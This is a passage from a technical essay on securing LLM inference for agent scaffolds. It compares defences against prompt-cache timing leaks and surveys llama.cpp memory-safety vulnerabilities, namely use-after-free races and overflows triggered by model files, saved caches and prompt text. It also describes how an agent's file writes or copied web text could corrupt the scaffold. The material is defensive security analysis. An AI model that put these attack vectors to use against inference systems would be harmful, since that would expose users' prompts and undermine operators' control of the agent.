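| Defence | Highest success rate of any attack | Change in the typical time to first token for public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | – |
| Separate caches | 1.0% | 44–46% longer |
| Salted keys | 0.0% | 44–46% longer |
| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | 2.0% | About the same |
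| Mirage | 0.4% | Within 1.5% |

Separate caches and salts block the attacks equally well and add the same overhead, because both make the server process a shared text again for each tenant. Differences of less than a percentage point in the attacks' success rates mean little, since an attacker can occasionally guess correctly without any leak. The overhead figures come from a 14-billion-parameter model. In a test with heavier traffic, sharing the cache let the server handle about 1.6 times as many requests.

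Neither cost applies to every service. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit, because different users rarely send prompts with long matching beginnings. Whether this is true depends on the traffic, as Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, show with three collections of prompts:

| Collection | Reuse within one user's requests | Reuse between users |
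|---|---|---|
| Multiturn Chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.1% |

Separate caches would preserve most of the reuse in the first collection and none in the last. In the same study's preliminary tests, they increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Agents can resemble either collection. Their long conversations benefit from a private cache, but the scaffold may also send the same instructions and tool descriptions for every customer, which separate caches could not reuse across customers.

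### Sharing only what seems safe

Selective sharing is meant to let tenants reuse each other's cache entries only when this does no harm. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, makes every new entry private and then checks its text in the background. Simple rules look for patterns such as email addresses, a small language model checks for what the rules miss, and the main model handles uncertain cases. If SafeKV finds nothing sensitive, it lets other tenants reuse the entry. It also monitors how shared entries are used and makes one private again if the pattern looks like probing.

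In multi-turn conversations with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 50.4%, and SafeKV lengthened it by 11.7%. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 118% and 34.3%. SafeKV kept attackers from reliably telling cache hits from misses in over 94% of attack periods on average.

Sensitive text that the checks wrongly approve remains exposed until SafeKV detects the probing. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts, but only about 50% on longer ones where the meaning depended on context. The main model was over 90% accurate on those, but SafeKV uses it only when the small model is unsure, so the small model's confident mistakes get no second check. SafeKV also looks mainly for personal information, so it may share a confidential source file that contains no names or numbers.

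CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, restricts cache sharing without judging the text. It records who created each cache entry and flags an entry when a second user reuses it. Other users can still reuse the flagged entry, but they can't continue from it into entries that someone else created. Compared with separate caches, this allowed up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower latency.

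The paper proves a form of noninterference for this rule. Let c₁ and c₂ be two states of the cache that differ only in the text of other users' entries, and let obs(c, B, r) be the sequence of hits and misses that B's request r produces in state c. Then

obs(c₁, B, r) = obs(c₂, B, r),

provided that r doesn't match the very first entry of another prompt and doesn't match any unflagged entry. These two conditions exclude a secret at the start of a prompt and a secret that B guesses correctly before anyone else has reused the entry. In four collections of real prompts, secrets appeared in the first entry of at most 1.35% of prompts, and a language model could guess a secret on the first try in 3.2% on average.

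CacheSolidarity can also stop isolating entries when the server is so busy that hits and misses look alike. The theorem doesn't cover those periods. Some caution about this feature seems warranted, because Abu Bakar still found a weak signal under heavy traffic.

### Binding cache keys to the requester

A salt protects tenants only if nobody else can use it. In August 2026, Addagada proposed KVGov, in which the server computes the salt from the identity that it has already verified:

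salt = HMAC(server's secret, requester's identity).

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the secret, so a client can't choose another tenant's salt by accident or on purpose. Computing the HMAC added about 1.3 microseconds, which is negligible next to a 33-millisecond answer. The main drawback is again the loss of reuse between tenants, which the study didn't measure.

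Addagada measured the leak on real hardware but tested KVGov only in a simulation. The simulation assumed that different salts never match, so every attack was bound to fail. The result confirms the logic of the design but doesn't test an implementation. KVGov also doesn't protect semantic caches, which need a separate search index for each tenant.

Addagada suggests recovering some of the lost speed by leaving the common beginning of a prompt unsalted and adding the salt where users' prompts start to differ. With 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, the first token would take an estimated 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Nobody has built this scheme yet, and current engines have no setting for it.

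This version is safe only if the common beginning isn't secret. Within one application it usually isn't, because every user's prompt already contains it. But the paper points out that such instructions often include a company's policies and tool definitions. If the server's other tenants can match the unsalted part, they may be able to learn about those instructions. To prevent this, the salt would have to start earlier, with one value for each company and another for each user.

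### Making a hit look like a miss

A provider can also keep one shared cache and hide the time it saves. The user waits as long as they would for a cache miss, but the GPU does less work. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, adds such delays only when they seem necessary. It counts how many different continuations people have recently tried after a sensitive prefix. By default, it answers the first at normal speed, then imitates a miss for later requests by delaying the entire stream of tokens. In one test, a legitimate first request took 150 milliseconds normally and 418 milliseconds while the prefix was under attack.

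The guarantee uses the distance δ between the delayed hits and real misses. One delayed request gives an observer an advantage of at most δ in telling them apart. For R independent repetitions, the bound is

1 − (1 − δ)ᴿ.

If δ is 0.01, a single request reveals very little, but the bound for 100 requests is 63%, so even a small mismatch could matter over many requests. The guarantee also assumes that Mirage has identified the beginning as sensitive and that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more. Yan and Zhang estimate δ by training a program to distinguish the two cases, so a better program might find a larger value.

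### What the scaffold can control

Most of these defences have to be implemented by whoever runs the inference server, but the scaffold sets how each prompt begins. In Addagada's example, two prompts that first differ at token 1,990 can share about 124 blocks, while two that first differ at token 5 share none. Starting each customer's prompts with a string unique to that customer therefore works much like a salt and requires no change to the server.

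The string should be random and secret, because anyone who knows it could put it at the start of their own prompts. It should also stay the same throughout a customer's conversations, or the scaffold will lose that customer's own cache hits too. The drawback is that the common instructions must be processed separately for each customer. When a gateway or application serves many customers through one provider account, the string may be the only thing separating their cache entries.

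## Local inference inside the scaffold's own process

None of the failures so far changed the scaffold's own variables. A faulty cache could return another customer's answer, for example, but it couldn't change a flag that the scaffold had already set. A scaffold that calls a model over a network is protected from such changes because it receives only a message. If it loads the model into its own process instead, a bug in the inference code can overwrite any of the scaffold's data.

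*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) compares remote and local inference. With remote inference, the provider runs the hardware and software and chooses how to isolate them. With local inference, the model's weights sit in memory on a machine the user controls, and the prompt never leaves that machine. People choose local inference for privacy, for cost, or because regulations forbid sending the data elsewhere. Many use llama.cpp, an open-source C and C++ library that also powers Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All. A scaffold can send requests to llama.cpp running as a separate server, or it can load the library into its own process and call its functions directly.

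### One address space

When a program starts, the operating system creates a process and gives it an address space, which is the set of memory addresses it can use. Address 5,000 in one process normally refers to different memory from address 5,000 in another, so neither process can accidentally change the other's variables. A library uses the address space of the process that loads it, so once a scaffold loads llama.cpp, the library's code can write to every address that the scaffold's code can.

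Python and Java check each memory access, so ordinary code can't write outside the object it is using. C and C++ mostly leave this to the programmer, who also decides when to free memory for reuse. Python's checks don't protect a Python scaffold from a C++ library it loads, because the library's code doesn't go through them.

A buffer overflow occurs when code writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Suppose the library reserves eight bytes and writes nine:

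| Address | Contents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–107 | The library's buffer | Empty | Eight 1s |
| 108 | The scaffold's variable `allowed` | 0 (false) | 1 (true) |

A use after free occurs when one part of a program frees memory and another part, which still has the address, uses that memory. If the program has since stored something else there, the code with the old address will read or overwrite the new data.

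Both errors are undefined behaviour, meaning that C and C++ place no limits on what the program does next. It may crash, carry on normally, or change unrelated data. Compilers may also assume that such errors never occur, so the program's behaviour may not match its source code. For a proof that the agent never does something forbidden, a crash is the best outcome, but it isn't guaranteed.

### A check that no longer counts

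Condition 2 for treating a call as one step was that its only effect is the value it returns. This scaffold depends on it:

```
1  allowed = inside_workspace(path)
2  note    = local_model("Describe this request: " + path)
3  log(note)
4  if allowed:
5      read_file(path)
```

If the model runs elsewhere, line 2 can put any text into `note` but can't change anything else. Let s be the contents of the process's memory before the call. The two cases are:

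- Remote call: s becomes s with `note` replaced by any text.
- In-process call with a memory error: s becomes any s′.

In the second case, `allowed` may change from false to true, or `path` may change after the check has passed. Repeating the check after line 2 doesn't repair the proof, because the call may also have changed the stored location of the workspace. If it changed the stored address of a function, the program may never reach line 4.

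A sound model of the call must therefore treat all of the process's memory as arbitrary. This is even worse than Certora's HAVOC_ALL, which still returns control to the caller. The only facts that still hold are those enforced outside the process, such as operating system file permissions. Moon and Varshney's assumption of effect exclusivity also fails, because corrupted code can open files or network connections without going through the scaffold's checked interface.

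A proof can instead assume that the library never makes a memory error. If that's true, an in-process call is as atomic as a remote one. But the assumption covers a lot of code. The early 2026 version of llama.cpp in Debian's archive has about 354,000 lines of C++.

### What the audit found

Tokarev and Itach, who work for the security company Cyera, published an audit of llama.cpp in August 2026. They examined three boundaries where other software or outside data meets the library's hand-managed memory:

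- On Android, code in Java or Kotlin keeps the addresses of models that the C++ code may free.
- In llama-server, the web server that comes with llama.cpp, threads handle requests while another thread may unload the model.
- In model files, numbers near the start tell the library how much memory to reserve and how far to read.

They found ten vulnerabilities. On 1 June 2026 they checked llama.cpp build b9445 and found five still unpatched, including both race conditions in the server, a flaw in restoring saved key-value caches, and an unchecked multiplication in a function that reserves memory for batches.

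The researchers had been reporting problems since July 2025. The maintainers closed several of the reports without a fix, and the researchers eventually published their own patches. The maintainers, who are volunteers, tell users in their policy not to run llama-server on untrusted networks and to run untrusted models only in a sandbox. They don't count problems in these areas as vulnerabilities. People can reasonably disagree about who is responsible for a server exposed to strangers, but this doesn't affect a proof about the scaffold, because a memory error breaks condition 2 whether or not anyone calls it a vulnerability.

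### Freeing a model that another thread is using

llama.cpp keeps the state of a generation in an object called a context. In its old Android sample, which many apps copied, every thread used the same global address for this object. Generation ran on a background thread to keep the screen responsive, while the thread that handled the screen could free the context:

| Event | The context's memory |
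|---|---|
| The background thread starts generating | In use |
| The user closes the chat, and the screen's thread frees the context | Free for reuse |
| Another part of the app stores data there | Holds unrelated data |
| The background thread generates the next token | Treated as a context again |

The sample had a lock, but it didn't cover both the freeing and the whole generation. The flaw affects builds b1886 through b7445 (VulnCheck, *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Race Condition Use-After-Free via llama-android.cpp*). Build b7446 removed the sample's code in December 2025, but Tokarev and Itach call the flaw only partially patched because the replacement still has no locks around its global addresses. The replacement's Kotlin code sends calls one at a time, but other C++ code in the same app can bypass that queue. Apps that copied the old sample also keep the flaw until their developers replace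 the copied code.

The race in llama-server comes from a feature that saves memory. If an operator sets an idle time, the server unloads the model when no requests have arrived for that long. According to llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation*, inference runs on a single dedicated thread, and the server handles incoming requests separately. The threads that handle requests also use the model's vocabulary, the table that turns text into tokens:

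| Event | Model and vocabulary |
|---|---|
| A request thread takes the lock, sees that the server is awake and releases the lock | Loaded |
| It starts to read a long request | Loaded |
| The main thread decides the server is idle and frees the model | Freed |
| The request thread uses the vocabulary's old address | Freed |

As in the browser cases, the check may be out of date by the time the code relies on it, but here the result is undefined behaviour instead of a misplaced click.

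The flaw has two official records because requests can reach the vocabulary in different ways. MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) covers six kinds of request that never enter the server's task queue. MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) covers the flaw more generally and warns that a stranger could run code on the server. In about one attempt in 100, Tokarev and Itach made the server read from an address they had chosen. They took the attack no further. On 7 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

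Neither record named a fixed build when MITRE last updated them on 14 August 2026. The range in their titles is misleading. Tokarev and Itach found both races in the later build b9445, so a build number above b9060 doesn't mean a server is safe. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* advises operators to turn idle sleep off and describes servers running without it as completely unaffected.

llama-server is a separate program, so this race doesn't directly change the variables of a scaffold that contacts it over a network. It can still damage the server's handling of other users' requests. A scaffold that loads the library and frees models to save memory could create the same race in its own process. The library gives it little help in avoiding this. A comment in llama.cpp's *server-context.h* warns that one function for getting the context is not safe to call from several threads and may return nothing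 while the server sleeps. Like a prompt, a comment can't enforce a guarantee.

### Files and text that cause memory errors

The wrong data can trigger other flaws even in a single thread. Several of these begin with an integer overflow. To reserve memory for n items of b bytes each, a program computes n × b. If the result doesn't fit in the number of bits available, the computer drops the highest bits. With 8-bit numbers, for example, 20 × 13 = 260 becomes 260 − 256 = 4, so the program reserves 4 bytes but writes 260.

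OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the code that reads GGUF files, llama.cpp's format for models. A malicious file could make llama.cpp read and write outside the memory it had reserved. The maintainers fixed the overflow in July 2025, and Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* lists fixed packages for llama.cpp and ggml, the library llama.cpp uses for calculations.

The fix "overlooked some areas" of the same file, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), and a malicious model could still cause a write of at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. A third flaw affected the function that calculates the size of a tensor, or array of numbers. In an example from GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), the function returns 4 megabytes for a tensor that needs exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of memory. The maintainers published an advisory for each of the three flaws.

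Saved key-value caches can cause the same problem. llama-server can write a conversation's cache to disk and restore it later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) explains that the restore code calculates the size of a write without checking for overflow. Someone who can write to the saved-cache folder could therefore corrupt the server's memory, including the model's weights and function addresses.

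A proof that allows for any return value still holds if the model's weights are corrupted, because corrupted weights only produce a different model. It no longer applies if a corrupted function address makes the process run the wrong code.

| Flaw | What triggers it | Affected builds in the record | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53630 | A model file | Those before the July 2025 fix | Fixed, but incompletely |
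| CVE-2026-27940 | A model file | Before b8146 | Fixed in b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | A model file | Before b7824 | Fixed in b7824 |
| CVE-2026-43629 | A saved cache | b4882–b9058 | Unpatched in b9445 on 1 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | A request as the server goes to sleep | b7492–b9060 | Unpatched in b9445 on 1 June; no fixed build listed on 14 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-70640 | Freeing a context during use on Android | b1886–b7445 | Old code removed in b7446; replacement only partly protected |

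An agent may be able to supply the dangerous data itself. If it can write files and its workspace includes the folder of saved caches, a model that can return any answer can return a request to write a malicious cache file there. The scaffold's policy would permit the write, and restoring the cache could then corrupt the process that loads it. The policy must therefore keep agents out of that folder and any folder the scaffold loads models from.

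File permissions don't protect against an attack that arrives in the prompt. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* describes an overflow in the tokenizer that carefully chosen text could trigger. Until the maintainers fixed it in build b5721, a web page that an agent copied into its prompt could in principle have caused a memory error before the model produced any tokens.

### Which repairs restore the boundary

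| Repair | Freeing a model during use | Overflow from a file or prompt | Does it restore the call boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching known bugs | Rarer | Rarer | No |
| A lock or reference count that covers use and release | Prevented | Unchanged | Only against this kind of race |
| Memory-safe code for all of inference | Prevented | Prevented | Yes |
| One sandbox around the scaffold and the model | Still possible | Still possible | No, but it limits the damage |
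| A separate process with checked messages | Can't change the scaffold's memory | Can't change the scaffold's memory | Yes, for the scaffold's memory |
| A separate process in its own sandbox | Can't change the scaffold's memory | Can't change the scaffold's memory | Yes, for memory and for any outside effects the sandbox blocks |

The lock has to cover the whole of each use, as well as the release:

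```
generate(prompt):
    lock.acquire_shared()        # several calls may hold this at once
    if model is None:
        answer = error
    else:
        answer = run(model, prompt)
    lock.release()

unload():
    lock.acquire_exclusive()     # waits until no call holds the lock
    if model is not None:
        free(model)
        model = None
    lock.release()
```

llama-server's mistake was to release the lock between the check and the use. The disadvantage of this version is that `unload` may have to wait for a long answer, which would freeze an Android app if the screen's thread did the waiting. The app can ask the generation to stop first, or use a reference count instead. Each call then registers that it is using the model, and the program frees the memory when the last user finishes. llama-cpp-ex's *ADR 009* describes this design in a library that connects llama.cpp to the programming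 language Elixir. It has no function for freeing a model directly, so an Elixir program can't free one too early.

An interface can also define the result of releasing a model before a call finishes. An experimental browser interface for language models has a `destroy()` method, and MDN's *LanguageModel* specifies that any call still running ends with an error. The scaffold can treat this error as another possible result of the call.

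None of these methods stops a malicious file from causing an overflow inside the C++ code. Preventing this would require all the inference code to be memory-safe, including the file reader and the tokenizer, because a safe wrapper doesn't fix an unsafe library. Even a language such as Rust lets programmers mark sections as unsafe, and much of the code that runs on graphics processors is not memory-safe. "Memory-safe inference" therefore usually means that there is less code to trust, but still some.

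Patching matters for security, but it can't support a proof unless somebody shows that no errors remain. The parser's fix, for example, was incomplete. After July 2025, a developer could have believed that this function was safe when it still had the same kind of bug.

### A process of its own

Running inference in a separate process suits a proof that lets the model call return any value. Even if malicious data takes over the inference process completely, that process can only send the scaffold a message, which the proof already allows for, so the proof doesn't need to cover llama.cpp's C++ code.

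The scaffold still has to read that message safely, by limiting its length, rejecting malformed text and checking that the answer has the expected type before using it. Code that uses messages from another process without checking them can bring the original problem back. For example, llama.cpp has a component that lets several machines share the work of running a model. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-34159* describes how this component skipped its bounds checks for some messages, which let anyone who could connect to it read and write its memory. The maintainers fixed this in build b8492, but in August 2026 CraftedSignal's *Use-After-Free Vulnerability in llama.cpp RPC Server* reported another memory error in the same component.

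Several programs already run inference in a separate process. llama-server has a router mode that runs each model in its own process, so the others keep running if one crashes, according to Hugging Face's *New in llama.cpp* (2025). Ollama also runs its model server in a separate process, and its API, documented on pkg.go.dev, includes a function that reports whether that process has exited.

The scaffold needs this information because a separate process can die without returning anything. In the forum thread *V1 Engine child process dies unnoticed; check_health() is a no-op*, a vLLM user reports that the main process kept sending requests to an inference process that had crashed. llama.cpp's *fix router mode deadlock on child crash and TOCTOU race in models_max* describes a similar bug that left a crashed model marked as "loading" forever. The scaffold should treat a crash, like a timeout,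 as a possible result of the call.

### What separate processes still share

Even with a separate address space, an inference process that runs under the same user account as the scaffold can usually edit the scaffold's files, including its settings and code. On some systems, it may also be able to change the scaffold's memory through debugging tools. Condition 2 then fails again, even though the call returned an ordinary message. The inference process should therefore run under its own account or in its own sandbox, with read-only access to the model file and no network access beyond its connection to the scaffold.

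All the processes on a machine also share its limited graphics memory. llama.cpp's developers had to make the router estimate how much memory each model needs on each device, and count how many requests are using a model before unloading it. One process can slow another down or make it fail when memory runs out. The scaffold can handle these slowdowns and failures as timeouts and errors, but they matter for a proof that the agent eventually finishes.

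The maintainers warn in their policy that attackers may be able to use side channels to learn about other programs on the same graphics processor, and they leave the isolation of tenants to whoever runs the system. Running the scaffold and the model in separate processes doesn't separate customers' prompts from each other if one inference process handles them all. A memory error in that process could still expose every prompt it has in memory, so an operator who needs to keep customers apart should give each one a separate inference process.
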